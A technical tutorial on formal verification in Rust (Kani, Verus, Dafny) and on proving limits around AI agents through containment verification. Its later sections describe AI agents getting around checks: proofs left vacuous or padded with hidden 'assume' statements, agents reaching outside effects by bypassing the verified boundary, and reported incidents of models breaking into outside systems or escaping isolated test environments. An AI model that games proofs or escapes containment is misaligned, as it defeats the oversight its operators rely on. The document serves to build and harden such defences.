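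Kani reports the failure "attempt to add with overflow" even though the harness contains no assertion. A 32-bit unsigned integer can hold at most 4,294,967,295, so if `spent` has that value and `cost` is 1, the sum does not fit. According to Ferrous Systems' *Building Robust Programs with Kani*, the addition by default panics in a debug build but wraps around in a release build. In a default release build, the sum therefore becomes 0, which is within any limit, and the worker allows the payment.

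This can happen even when the agent has spent little. If it has spent $10 of a $100 limit and requests a payment of $42,949,662.96, the sum also wraps to 0.

The repair is to use checked addition, which returns `None` if the sum does not fit:

```rust
fn within_limit(spent: u32, cost: u32, limit: u32) -> bool {
    match spent.checked_add(cost) {
        Some(total) => total <= limit,
        None => false,
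    }
}
```

The overflow report now disappears, but that alone is weak evidence. It would also disappear if the engineer used `wrapping_add`, which tells Rust that wrapping is intended, and the worker would still allow the $42 million payment. The harness needs to state what the right answer is, so the engineer replaces its last line with three:

```rust
    let allowed = within_limit(spent, cost, limit);
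    let sum = spent as u64 + cost as u64;
    assert!(allowed == (sum <= limit as u64));
```

The assertion repeats the calculation with 64-bit integers, which can always hold the sum of two 32-bit numbers, and requires the two answers to be equal. A function that refused every payment would therefore fail the check.

Kani reports success for the repaired function. It has proved that, for all values of the three 32-bit unsigned integers, `within_limit` does not panic and returns true exactly when the mathematical sum of `spent` and `cost` is at most `limit`.

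### From the harness to a formula

The spending limit has no loop, and loops cause most of the difficulty in this kind of checking. Suppose a worker first adds up a batch of three costs:

```rust
let mut total: u32 = 0;
let mut i = 0;
while i < 3 {
    total += costs[i];
    i += 1;
}
```

A harness that lets the three costs take any values goes through these steps:

1. Rust's own compiler parses the code, checks the types and produces its mid-level representation (MIR), a simplified version of the program. Kani takes over at this point, in place of the part that would produce machine code. A later representation would have lost facts that Kani needs, such as that a boolean is always 0 or 1.

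2. Kani inserts its checks, such as one that each addition fits, and translates the result into a GOTO program, the form that CBMC accepts. The program includes the functions that the harness calls.

3. CBMC unwinds the loop. It replaces the loop with copies of its body, each of which runs only if the loop's condition, `i < 3`, still holds. After the last copy it adds an unwinding assertion, which requires the condition to be false by then. Kani's bound generally has to be one more than the number of passes, so this loop needs a bound of 4.

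4. CBMC converts the program to single-assignment form, in which every assignment creates a new version of the variable. The one variable `total` becomes `total0`, `total1`, `total2` and `total3`, and each assignment becomes an equation.

5. CBMC joins the equations and the negated checks in one formula, and a solver looks for values that make it true.

In Delmas and colleagues' notation, where *P*ₖ is the program with its loops unwound up to the bound *k*, and φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the checks, the formula is:

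ψₖ = SSA(*P*ₖ) ∧ (¬φ₁ ∨ ¬φ₂ ∨ …)

SSA(*P*ₖ) stands for the equations from step 4. For the batch of costs, the main parts of the formula are:

```
    total0 = 0
and total1 = total0 + costs[0]
and total2 = total1 + costs[1]
and total3 = total2 + costs[2]
and (   total0 + costs[0] does not fit in 32 bits
     or total1 + costs[1] does not fit in 32 bits
     or total2 + costs[2] does not fit in 32 bits
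     or the loop has not finished )
```

According to its documentation, CBMC represents each 32-bit number as 32 true-or-false variables and describes addition bit by bit, as a processor's circuits would perform it. Here the solver can satisfy the formula with costs of 4,294,967,295, 1 and 0. CBMC then translates the bits back into a run of the program that ends in an overflow.

Kani can also turn the failing values into an ordinary Rust unit test, which a programmer can step through in a debugger. This works for panics but not for errors such as bad pointers, which may have no visible effect when the test runs.

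Kani reports each check as a success, a failure, unreachable or undetermined. "Unreachable" means that no run covered by the harness reaches the check, so the check passes trivially and is not evidence that the code is correct. "Undetermined" means that Kani could not decide whether the check holds. For example, if the bound on a loop is too low, the unwinding assertion fails and Kani marks the other checks as undetermined.

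A high enough loop bound doesn't guarantee that Kani will finish. Firecracker, an Amazon program for running lightweight virtual machines, uses Euclid's algorithm to find the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. The algorithm's loop runs at most 93 times, so a bound of 94 is enough. But when Delmas and colleagues used Kani to check the algorithm for all possible inputs, the solver had not finished after an hour.

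### What Kani checks without an assertion

Kani found the overflow because it adds certain checks to every program. The list below combines Delmas and colleagues' account with Kani's *Soundness* page.

| Check | Default |
|---|---|
| Integer overflow, and shifts by too many bits | On |
| Division or remainder by zero | On |
| Array index out of bounds | On |
| Pointers that are null, misaligned, out of bounds or refer to freed memory | On |
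| Any panic, including a failed assertion | On |
| Conversion of infinity or "not a number" to an integer | On |
| Memory that the program never frees | On |
| Values that are invalid for their type, such as a boolean that is neither 0 nor 1 | Off |
| Reading memory before the program has initialised it | Off |

The last two are off because they make the solver's work harder, and Kani's developers still label them unstable. A team whose code converts raw bytes into typed values should consider turning them on.

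Kani's built-in checks need no specification, so a harness without assertions is a reasonable first step. It shows whether Kani supports the code and can finish in an acceptable time. It can also expose failures on inputs the function was never meant to receive. The engineer can exclude those inputs with `kani::assume` and then add assertions about what the function should compute.

### Firecracker's clock

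Some code depends on things that Kani cannot analyse, such as the time. Firecracker limits how much data each virtual machine can read and write, so that one customer cannot slow down the others. Each machine has a supply of tokens, uses one for every byte, and receives new ones at a fixed rate. The engineers wanted to prove that no machine can exceed its limit, but the number of new tokens depends on when the program reads the clock.

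Kani lets a harness replace a function with a stand-in called a stub. An account of the work for Kani (2023) describes how the engineers replaced the operating system's clock with a stub that returns arbitrary times that never decrease. The first reading is always zero, because only the gap between readings matters and fewer unknowns make the solver faster. Each later reading can have any number of seconds at least as large as the last one and any number of nanoseconds below one billion, but if the seconds have not changed, the nanoseconds must not be lower than before. Time then becomes another unknown in the formula, and one proof can cover every possible gap between two readings.

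They expected the proof to succeed, because they had already proved the code correct by hand. Kani reported a failure. The account explains the error with small numbers. Suppose a machine earns 2 tokens every 3 nanoseconds, and 11 nanoseconds have passed:

- The code calculates 11 × 2 ÷ 3 and rounds down, so it grants 7 tokens.
- It then calculates how long 7 tokens take to earn, 7 × 3 ÷ 2 = 10.5 nanoseconds, and rounds that down to 10.
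- It moves its record of the last update forward by 10 nanoseconds, so the remaining half nanosecond counts again towards the next token.

The mistake in the hand proof was confusing rounding down with rounding up. A customer who timed requests precisely could use the rounding error to exceed the limit by up to 0.01%. Rounding the time up fixed the bug. Kani exposed four other bugs in the same component, and AWS's *How Open Source Projects are Using Kani to Write Better Software* reports that the engineers fixed them all.

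The result relies on the stub, because Kani does not compare a stub with the function it replaces. Firecracker uses a clock that never runs backwards, so the stub is reasonable here. A proof with this stub would not apply to a program whose clock an administrator could set back.

### Bugs in production code

Firecracker also shares memory with each virtual machine, and a hostile customer can write anything there. The engineers' harnesses filled this memory with arbitrary bytes. Kani found that a customer could place part of a message queue in addresses reserved for devices, which made Firecracker panic while starting up.

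Amazon's s2n-quic implements QUIC, a protocol for sending encrypted data over the internet. Its function `try_fit` calculates how much data fits in the space left in a packet. The calculation is tricky because the packet also stores the data's length, which takes one byte for lengths up to 63 but two bytes for 64. With 65 bytes free, only 63 bytes of data fit, leaving one byte unused, because 64 bytes of data would need 66 bytes.

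The team first tested the function with fuzzing, in which a tool generates many inputs and favours those that reach new parts of the code. Fuzzing found no failure in 16,777,216 executions over more than ten minutes, while Kani found one in 20 seconds.

Wesley Rosenblum, an s2n-quic engineer writing for Kani (2023), says that the fault was in the test, whose description of correct behaviour was too strict, and not in `try_fit`. The failed check required the data to fill the space exactly, which is impossible when 65 bytes are free. Delmas and colleagues present the case as their most striking result, and it does show that Kani can reach an input that fuzzing misses.

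In another s2n-quic function, a programmer had removed a cap on packet numbers while making the code faster. Kani found the error in under three seconds, and fuzzing found it in under a minute. The team had also optimised a calculation that averages network delays, and Kani took 45 seconds to prove that the old and new versions agree to the millisecond for every pair of 32-bit inputs.

The Cedar bug was in a function that checks whether one piece of text contains another at least twice. Rust stores text as bytes, and a character such as "é" takes more than one byte. If the search text was such a character, the function could cut the text in the middle of a character, which makes a Rust program panic. Cedar's tests and the differential testing against its Lean reference had both missed this.

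Delmas and colleagues count eleven bugs in four projects that "testing and fuzzing missed", but by their own breakdown fuzzing had missed only three, the two in Firecracker and the `try_fit` failure. Ordinary tests had missed six others in Hifitime, a time library that the next section discusses. Most of the projects had chosen to adopt Kani, so they may be favourable cases. Still, the Firecracker bugs are good evidence, since both were at a security boundary and a hand proof had missed one of them.

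Teams can use both fuzzing and Kani. The s2n-quic engineers write each harness once with Bolero, a testing framework that can pass it to either a fuzzer or Kani. Kani's *From Fuzzing to Proof* (2022) recommends continuing to fuzz code even after proving it, because the proof assumes that the hardware and operating system work correctly. Kani is fast enough that Firecracker and s2n-quic run their harnesses on every code change. Firecracker's 34 harnesses take 21 minutes, and s2n-quic's 102 take 23.

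### What a successful check leaves open

Kani analyses only sequential code. Suppose the agent has spent $60 of its $100 limit and two workers each consider a payment of $30. If both call `within_limit` before either records its payment, each call correctly finds that a total of $90 is within the limit, but the two payments bring the total to $120. The proof about the function still holds. The engineer has to rule out this overspending in the design, as with the approval.

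Kani also does not model Rust's aliasing rules, which restrict when two pointers may refer to the same memory. Unsafe code can break these rules and still pass all of Kani's checks. The compiler may rely on the rules when it optimises the program, so code that passes could still misbehave. Delmas and colleagues recommend also running Miri, a tool that detects such violations only in the runs it executes.

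Code written in other languages, inline assembly, and operations such as reading a file need stubs. If a harness can reach a construct that Kani doesn't support, Kani fails the harness instead of ignoring the construct. Each stub adds an assumption, so anyone judging the result should ask for a list of the stubs. Kani and CBMC are also part of the trusted base, and CBMC has limits. By default, for example, it can mishandle a program that allocates more than 65,536 objects.

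A result covers only the inputs that the harness allows. If an engineer adds the seemingly harmless assumption that `spent` never exceeds `limit`, the proof will not cover an account whose owner lowers the limit below what the agent has already spent. If no input satisfies the assumptions, every check passes; a later section explains how to detect this.

The harness can also allow inputs that the real program can never produce. `kani::any()` returns only valid values of each type, so a boolean is always true or false, but it does not enforce the program's own rules, such as that a duration's nanosecond field must stay below one billion. If a check fails on an input that breaks such a rule, the engineer has to decide whether to exclude the input or make the function reject it. Rejecting it is safer if the value comes from outside the program.

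Input size is often the tightest limit on a Kani proof. For text or a list of varying length, the engineer has to choose a maximum length, which may have to be small. In Kani's tutorial, checking code that clears a buffer of 100 cells takes 3.8 seconds, but the tutorial warns that some proofs become slow after only five passes through a loop. Parsers are especially difficult because some of their bugs may appear only on inputs longer than 10 or 20 characters. For the gate, it would make sense to separate the code that reads a payment request from the code that compares the amounts. Kani can then prove the comparison correct for every possible amount, while fuzzing tests longer requests. For some loops, a contract can remove the size limit.

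## Extending Kani with contracts, and choosing another Rust tool

Kani could not finish checking Firecracker's greatest-common-divisor function because it had to make 94 copies of the loop, each with a 64-bit division. A contract lets Kani check the loop by induction instead.

The function starts with two numbers and repeatedly divides the first by the second, keeping the second number and the remainder. From 48 and 18 it goes to 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, and returns 6. With a simple contract it looks like this:

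```rust
#[kani::requires(x > 0 && y > 0)]
#[kani::ensures(|answer| *answer > 0)]
fn gcd(x: u64, y: u64) -> u64 {
    let (mut a, mut b) = (x, y);
    #[kani::loop_invariant(a > 0)]
    #[kani::loop_decreases(b)]
    while b != 0 {
        (a, b) = (b, a % b);
    }
    a
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must be true when another function calls `gcd`. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must be true when `gcd` returns. The loop invariant must hold before the first pass and after every pass.

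The last annotation names a decreasing measure, a whole number that gets smaller on every pass but never goes below zero. Here the measure is `b`, because a remainder is always smaller than the divisor. A whole number cannot keep decreasing forever without going below zero, so the loop must end. If the engineer leaves the measure out, Kani warns that it has not ruled out an endless loop.

Kani now examines the loop body only twice, however many passes the real program would make:

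1. The first pass starts from the real values of `x` and `y`, and Kani checks that the invariant holds at the start.
2. Kani then gives every variable that the loop changes an arbitrary value and assumes only the invariant. This covers the state after any number of passes. It runs the body again and checks that the invariant still holds and that `b` has fallen.

For the code after the loop, Kani assumes only that the invariant holds and that `b` is zero.

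A contract also has a write set, which is the memory that the function may change. Suppose the gate has a function that adds a payment to the agent's running total:

```rust
#[kani::requires(*spent <= limit && cost <= limit - *spent)]
#[kani::ensures(|_| *spent == old(*spent) + cost)]
fn record(spent: &mut u32, cost: u32, limit: u32) {
    *spent += cost;
}
```

Here `old(*spent)` is the total before the call. Kani infers from `&mut` that the function may change `spent`, and it reports a failure if the function writes anywhere else. Kani can't infer this from a raw pointer, so the engineer has to list the memory the function may change in a `modifies` line.

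### What the divisor proof established

Delmas and colleagues used a stronger invariant than the one above, also requiring `a` and `b` to have the same common divisors as `x` and `y`. With the Z3 solver, all 202 of Kani's checks passed in 0.54 seconds.

However, the postcondition still only required the result to be above 0, which a function that always returned 1 would satisfy. The natural postcondition is that the result divides both `x` and `y`. A person can derive this from the stronger invariant. When the loop ends, `b` is 0, which every positive number divides, so `a` divides both `a` and `b`, and therefore `x` and `y`. To make the same argument, the solver has to apply a statement about every possible divisor to the result, which Z3 could not do automatically for 64-bit remainders.

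The stronger invariant also has a problem as printed in the paper. It is not inductive, because it covers only divisors up to `a`. Suppose `x` and `y` are both 2, `a` is 1 and `b` is 2. The program never reaches this state, but the state satisfies the invariant because 1 is the only divisor in range. After one more pass, `a` is 2 and `b` is 1, and the invariant fails because 2 divides `x` and `y` but not `b`. Kani should have rejected that step, so either the team checked slightly different code or one of the tools missed a failure. The proved postcondition does not depend on this part of the invariant. Each pass sets `a` to `b`, and the loop runs only while `b` is not 0, so `a` stays above 0.

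### Using the contract in place of the function

Firecracker's rate limiter calls `gcd` to simplify a ratio. If the harness for the rate limiter includes `stub_verified(gcd)`, Kani does not analyse the loop in `gcd` again. It checks that both inputs are above 0 at the call, then continues with an arbitrary result above 0. Checking the rate limiter takes seconds instead of hours.

This weak postcondition is enough to show that the caller never divides by zero when it divides by the result, but not that the simplified ratio equals the original. A weak postcondition can make a true property impossible to prove, but it cannot make the caller's proof wrong, because the arbitrary results include the real one. An ordinary stub, such as the one for Firecracker's clock, does not guarantee that its results include the real one.

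### Hifitime

Hifitime is a Rust library for precise timekeeping, used on the Blue Ghost Mission 1 Moon landing. It stores a duration as a count of centuries and a count of nanoseconds. After every calculation, the `normalize` function moves any full centuries from the nanosecond count to the century count.

The library's author, who had little experience of formal verification, began with 11 harnesses that checked only for panics and similar failures. These harnesses exposed eight kinds of bug that 78 existing tests had missed. The project later added many more harnesses, but 57 of the 158 it generated automatically exceeded their 60-second limit. Kani was reanalysing the loop in `normalize` for every function that called it.

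After Delmas and colleagues gave `normalize` a contract, checking each caller took less than a second. They then proved 153 functional properties, such as that addition gives the same answer in either order and that the leap-year rule is correct.

The work exposed six new bugs. One function subtracted where it should have added, so it gave wrong answers for negative durations of more than a century. The fix changed one character, but the team also had to correct an existing test that had the wrong answer as its expected result. The postcondition did not repeat the error because the researchers had based it on the documented format of a duration, not on the function's output. Another bug allowed two durations to be equal while one was also less than the other.

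The harnesses have 1,674 lines, about 18% of the library's size, although the paper gives 22%. Delmas and colleagues cite a much higher ratio, five lines of proof per line of code, for projects using Verus, another Rust verifier. But Verus projects often prove more complex properties.

An AI coding assistant wrote the contracts. A researcher chose the functions, explained the library and reviewed the results, while the assistant wrote annotations, ran Kani and revised them. Three of its attempts failed:

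- One postcondition called the function it was describing, which doubled the size of the formula, and the solver timed out.
- One harness allowed a time scale that requires calculating sines, and the solver timed out again.
- One contract made Kani generate code that Rust does not allow in that kind of function, so it did not compile.

Delmas and colleagues argue that nobody has to trust such specifications, because Kani checks them against the code. They acknowledge, however, that a contract that guarantees nothing would pass. Kani cannot detect a postcondition that is true but too weak, and none of these three failures was a false statement about the code. Someone still has to read each postcondition and decide whether it is worth proving.

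### The Rust standard library

Almost every Rust program uses the standard library, which has about 34,000 functions, including roughly 7,500 unsafe ones. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that pays people to verify parts of it. In the contest's first sixteen months, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, which can cover only a small fraction of the library.

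The team then built Autoharness, a tool that writes a harness for each function it can handle. Each harness calls its function with an arbitrary value of the correct type for every argument. Autoharness generated 16,748 harnesses, and the project runs them all on every code change, which takes 69 minutes.

Of the 16,748 functions that autoharness tried to verify, only 11,970 passed. The other 4,778 failed because of time limits, unsupported features or operations that Kani has no description of. Autoharness skipped another 17,207 functions. More than half of those are generic functions, which work with many types, but Kani can check them for only one specific type at a time.

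| Functions that passed | With a contract | Without a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe functions | 184 | 622 |
| Safe functions that contain unsafe code | 44 | 926 |
| Other safe functions | 67 | 10,127 |

If a function passes without a contract, no input causes any of the memory errors that Kani checks for. The function could still give wrong answers. For example, a sorting function that left every list unsorted could pass.

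The 622 unsafe functions without contracts need the most care. Programmers normally mark a function unsafe because some inputs are dangerous, so it is surprising that these functions pass for every input. Some may be dangerous only in ways that Kani does not check for, such as aliasing violations. For others, Kani's checks may be incomplete. Cook and colleagues treat all 622 as candidates for human review. The strongest results are for the 989 functions that contributors verified against contracts, mostly with handwritten harnesses.

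The campaign found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities. It did find missing `unsafe` labels, incorrect safety comments and, through random testing, wrong results from some vector operations. Contributors used a different tool, VeriFast, for linked lists, and its proof covers lists of any length. Nobody has yet completed the challenges on atomic types and `Arc`, which threads use to share data.

### Choosing a tool

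The comparison below draws on Delmas and colleagues, Cook and colleagues, and *Corten* (2026), which presents a newer Rust verifier. Every tool depends on an accurate account of what Rust code means, but Rust has no official formal specification.

| Tool | Best suited to | Concurrency | Work required | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miri | Memory errors and aliasing violations in test runs | Detects data races in those runs | Tests | Miri; gives no proof |
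| Kani | Panics, overflow, memory errors and simple functional properties | No | Harnesses, then optional contracts | Kani's translation, CBMC and a solver |
| ESBMC | Similar properties to Kani's, with another solver and proof by induction | Not for Rust code that reaches it through Kani | Kani harnesses | Kani's translation, ESBMC and a solver |
| Verus | Full correctness, including complex data structures | Yes | Contracts and a large amount of proof code | Verus and Z3 |
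| Creusot | Correctness of mostly safe code, including generic code | None listed in *Corten* | Contracts, and sometimes loop invariants | Creusot, the Why3 platform and solvers |
| Aeneas | Safe code with a mathematical specification | No | Interactive proofs, for example in Lean | Aeneas's translation and the proof assistant |

A team whose code contains unsafe blocks should start by running its existing tests under Miri, which requires no specification. Kani is the best next step for a function with small inputs, such as the gate's spending check.

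Verus is a better choice than Kani for code that several threads share, or for a data structure that can grow without limit. The gate's store of approvals may be both shared and unbounded. With Kani, a team can show that one worker handles an approval correctly. Verus can express the stronger property that two workers never claim the same approval, but the team has to write the proof.

Creusot suits generic libraries because one proof can cover every type. Aeneas translates Rust into a purely functional program, with no mutable state, and the engineer proves theorems about that program. This works well in cryptography, where specifications are already mathematical. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes using Aeneas and a similar tool to connect production code to cryptographic definitions based on Lean's mathematical library.

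ESBMC is worth trying when Kani's solver is too slow. According to the Rust Foundation's *Expanding the Rust Formal Verification Ecosystem*, it began as a version of CBMC for concurrent programs and now reads the intermediate code that Kani produces. A mistake in Kani's translation would affect both tools, so ESBMC is not a fully independent check.

SeaBMC may be faster still. Tafese, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Case Studies*, ran Kani and SeaBMC on the same 83 harnesses. SeaBMC was usually about ten times faster and timed out once, while Kani timed out five times. The researchers were testing their own tool, SeaBMC, and the times exclude compilation.

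### Can AI write the proofs that Verus needs?

The main drawback of Verus is the amount of proof code it requires, but AI models can now write much of it. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues collected 849 proof tasks from eight real systems, including operating systems and storage software. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of them, at an average cost of about $14 per task.

In 460 of these tasks, human experts had already done some of the hard thinking by breaking the original proof into smaller lemmas, and the AI received the statements of those lemmas without their proofs. Without the statements, Opus 4.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and the cost rose to $52 per task. On the hardest project, a controller for the cluster manager Kubernetes, it proved only 41%, at $96 each. It often struggled there to find a strong enough inductive invariant.

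Newer models do better. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) translated TLA+ specifications into Verus and selected 40 properties to prove, ten of them about liveness. Claude Opus 5 proved all 40, usually on its first attempt, while the weakest of the eleven models tested proved none. Claude Opus 5 also solved 99.3% of an older set of 150 short Verus problems.

These proofs cover designs rather than running code. Strelbytska and colleagues leave connecting the translated designs to implementations for future work, and they cannot guarantee that every translation is faithful to the original.

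One of their cases also shows that a valid proof can mean little. An AI agent claimed that a Raft-like protocol could elect two leaders in one term. A second agent reviewed the claim and found that the first step of the supposed counterexample was impossible. The first agent then proved that each term has at most one leader. But the specification mistakenly stopped any server from becoming a candidate in a cluster of two or more, so the property was true only because no election could take place.

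### Proofs with missing steps

A Verus proof can also pass because it leaves out the difficult part. The function below should allow a payment only if it fits within the limit:

```rust
fn within_limit(spent: u32, cost: u32, limit: u32) -> (allowed: bool)
    ensures allowed == (spent + cost <= limit)
{
    assume(false);
    true
}
```

It allows every payment, yet Verus accepts it. An `assume` statement makes Verus treat something as true without proof, and anything can be proved from a false assumption.

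An engineer may legitimately use such statements to assume a fact about hardware or an outside library, or as placeholders in an unfinished proof. The final report can look the same in both cases, so a leftover placeholder can go unnoticed. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut used Claude to verify a doubly linked list, in which each item links to the ones before and after it. The result was "45 verified, 0 errors", but the proof still contained 11 `assume` statements. All 11 concerned the connection between the links in memory and the order of the list, which was central to what they wanted to prove.

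They then wrote detailed instructions for AI agents and tried again. Four runs on the same list produced proofs with 46, 18, 0 and 0 `assume` statements. Runs on two other kinds of list had none, but each relied on eight axioms, which are also unproved and don't show up in a count of `assume` statements.

Strelbytska and colleagues use two automatic checks to prevent this. The first compares the finished file with the original task and rejects any change to the program or its specification. The second rejects any new use of `assume`, `admit`, `axiom` or `external_body`. The `external_body` label makes Verus trust a function's contract without checking its code. This check searches the whole file because an agent could import `admit` under another name or hide an `assume` inside a macro. A team using AI to write Verus proofs should run both checks outside the agent's control and ask for a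 written reason for every remaining assumption.

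## Proving limits on what an AI agent can do

The agent that sends commands to the approval gate is a neural network, which TLA+, Kani and Verus cannot analyse. Engineers can avoid analysing it by assuming that the agent may return any value its output type allows, and proving that the surrounding software still maintains the invariant. They call this assumption "havoc".

The TLA+ version of the gate already relied on it, because any idle worker could act on the command at any time. In Kani, `kani::any()` does the same for a function's inputs. The example below uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The agent can either request a payment under a numbered approval or stop:

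```
datatype Action = Pay(approval: nat) | Stop
datatype Event = Paid(approval: nat) | NoEffect

method {:extern} ChooseAction() returns (a: Action)

method Handle(a: Action, unused: set<nat>)
  returns (event: Event, left: set<nat>)
  ensures event.Paid? ==> event.approval in unused && event.approval !in left
  ensures left <= unused
{
  if a.Pay? && a.approval in unused {
    event, left := Paid(a.approval), unused - {a.approval};
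  } else {
    event, left := NoEffect, unused;
  }
}
```

`ChooseAction` stands for the AI. It has no body, so Dafny has to allow for every possible `Action`, including payments under approvals that don't exist. `Handle` is the code being verified. Its postconditions require that a payment happens only under an unused approval, that this approval then becomes used, and that no used approval becomes unused again. If the program handles one request at a time and passes `left` on to the next call, no sequence of requests can produce two payments under one approval.

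The proof holds even for a hostile agent, and it stays valid if the company switches to another AI model. However, this method cannot prove anything that depends on the agent's cooperation. The agent might answer `Stop` every time, so there is no proof that any invoice ever gets paid.

### Containment verification

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) turns this assumption into a general method for agentic frameworks, the software that connects an AI model to tools and files. Verifying the container instead of the AI is an older idea. For example, *Verification & Containment* (Kumar, 2019) presented a box for an AI "oracle" in x86 machine code, as part of research that aims to remove compilers and operating systems from the trusted base.

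In Moon and Varshney's method, the AI can only issue typed actions, which are requests from a fixed list with defined arguments. The framework responds to each action with a boundary event, which is either an effect on the outside world or, if the framework rejects the action, no effect. In the code above, `Pay(7)` is an action and `Paid(7)` is a boundary event.

The safety policy is a statement Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) about the state *s* before a step, the action *a*, the event *e* and the state *s*′ afterwards. For the gate, the policy could require that if *e* is a payment, its approval is unused in *s* and used in *s*′.

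The method uses two descriptions of the framework. One is a short abstract design and the other is a detailed state machine. The abstract gate might track only a set of unused approvals, while the detailed one tracks database rows. The proof then has to establish four facts:

- The abstract design obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
- The two descriptions start in matching states.
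- From matching states, the abstract design can match any detailed step, using the same action. The two events match, and so do the states afterwards.
- Whenever an abstract step obeys the policy, the matching detailed step obeys its own version of the policy.

Moon and Varshney's soundness theorem establishes that, given these facts, every step of the detailed machine obeys the policy, whatever AI chooses the actions. The proof starts from any run of the detailed machine. The starting states match, so the abstract design can match the first detailed step with the same action. The resulting states also match, so it can match the second step, and so on through the run. This produces an abstract run with exactly the actions the AI chose. The design is safe for all sequences of actions, so every step of the abstract run obeys the policy, and so does each matching detailed step.

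The argument does not depend on how the AI makes its choices. It is otherwise a standard refinement proof, so most of the work is showing that the four facts hold for a real framework.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A developer describes an agent as a graph of nodes, and PocketFlow's dispatch loop moves between nodes according to the action each returns. The version they verified accepts four kinds of action. Its policy lets the agent read files only in a workspace folder, call only allowlisted tools, and take a limited number of steps.

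AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. The researchers did two runs on each of two agent programs, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every proof succeeded, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through a graph. The researchers then compiled the verified Dafny code into Python and tested it with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

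The guarantee therefore applies to the Python that Dafny generates. A team that installs the ordinary PocketFlow package doesn't get it.

The AI model, its training and its prompts are outside the trusted base, which consists of:

- the policy
- the definitions of which states and events match
- Dafny's verifier and compiler
- the code that turns the AI's raw text into a typed action
- the assumption that no effect bypasses the framework

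The proof also doesn't cover concurrency, timing or hardware faults.

Even a short policy can be wrong. The published theorem guarantees that every path the agent reads starts with the name of the workspace folder. But `/work/../payroll` starts with `/work` and leads to `/payroll`, which is outside the workspace. The agent could read that folder without violating the theorem unless other code resolves the path first.

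One of the four runs also produced a vacuous proof. An AI that can see the code may write a specification that just restates it, so Moon and Varshney's system normally hides the code from the step that writes the property. For comparison, they ran each program with the code visible too. Both versions started from a template with lists of tool calls and allowed tools, but the document-retrieval program instead keeps lists of the documents it has read and the allowed documents.

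When the code was hidden, the AI treated each document as a tool call, so the allowlist rule limited which documents the agent could read. Once it had access to the code, the AI found that the template did not fit and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule "every tool call is on the allowlist" was then true because there were no tool calls, and no rule limited which documents the agent could read.

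This empty proof passed all three of the system's automatic checks. They confirm that the Dafny file is valid, that the proof fails without its main invariant, and that it fails when an AI inserts a plausible error. None checks whether each policy rule ever applies. Moon and Varshney recommend adding a check that the agent can reach a state in which the list is not empty.

### Complete mediation

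The theorem covers real payments and real file reads only if every outside effect passes through the checked boundary. This condition is called complete mediation, though Moon and Varshney call it "effect exclusivity". Their proof assumes the condition and cannot establish it, because the proof describes only the effects included in the model.

Even without the bank password, an agent can bypass the gate if it can reach the bank through a browser that is already logged in. A tool that runs arbitrary shell commands is especially dangerous because the policy can control whether the agent runs a command but not what the command does. Moon and Varshney therefore advise developers to give agents a narrow list of specific actions.

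*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, and Anthropic believes the intended isolation would have prevented the incidents.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. That is true of actions that go through the modelled boundary, but a more capable agent may be better at finding a way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a separate case in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Moon and Varshney recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox,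 which limits what the agent's process can reach if something bypasses the framework. Testing the boundary from the agent's side before relying on it also makes sense, for example by trying to open an outside connection.

### OpenClaw's design models

OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that people can use through messaging apps. Its developers have described some of its security rules in TLA+ and checked them with TLC. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* lists the claims, several of which resemble the gate's invariant:

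- **Approvals:** The agent can run a command on a connected machine only if the command is on an allowlist and, where the owner has required it, a person approves it live. Each approval has a token that prevents anyone from using it again.
- **Session isolation:** Private messages from different people do not end up in the same session unless the owner has linked the people or configured OpenClaw to combine them.
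- **Pairing:** Requests to pair with the agent expire, and there is a limit on how many can be pending, even when several arrive at once.

The page lists 18 checks that should pass and 17 deliberately faulty versions that should fail. In one faulty version, OpenClaw counts the pending pairing requests in one step and adds the new request in another. It can then find a free place for each of two requests before adding either, much as two workers could both find the gate's approval unused. If TLC didn't report a violation here, the developers would know that their check could not detect this kind of race. Any team that writes a design model can copy this practice with little extra work.

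The evidence for OpenClaw itself is weaker. According to the documentation, the design models are separate from the TypeScript code and may drift from it, and TLC's results hold only within the bounds it explored. OpenClaw's automatic tests do not run the models. The repository that contained the models is no longer publicly accessible, so outsiders cannot currently reproduce the results.

In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation listed the claim that message routing keeps private sessions isolated by default, but the product's default was a single session for all private messages. OpenClaw's guide warned that one person's private messages would be visible to another. By October, the documentation described the shared session as the default and claimed strict separation only for the settings that turn it on. TLC could have passed the original claim every time because it does not read the product's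 settings.

### A Kani proof of a fail-closed decision

Kani avoids this kind of drift by checking the code that runs. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a Rust service from ARYA Labs that authorises an AI agent's actions. The system is meant to fail closed, refusing an action if the service is unavailable.

Part of this behaviour comes from a circuit breaker in the code that calls the service. After repeated failures, the breaker opens and blocks further calls. After a cooldown, it allows one trial call to check whether the service has recovered. The function `gate_decision` decides whether a call may go ahead. Its inputs are the breaker's state (closed, open or half-open), whether the cooldown has passed, and whether a trial call is already in progress.

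Dobrin and Chmiel used four Kani harnesses to prove that the function permits a call in only three situations: the breaker is closed, it is half-open with no trial in progress, or it is open and the cooldown has passed. The production code calls this same function, so the proof applies to the real decision logic.

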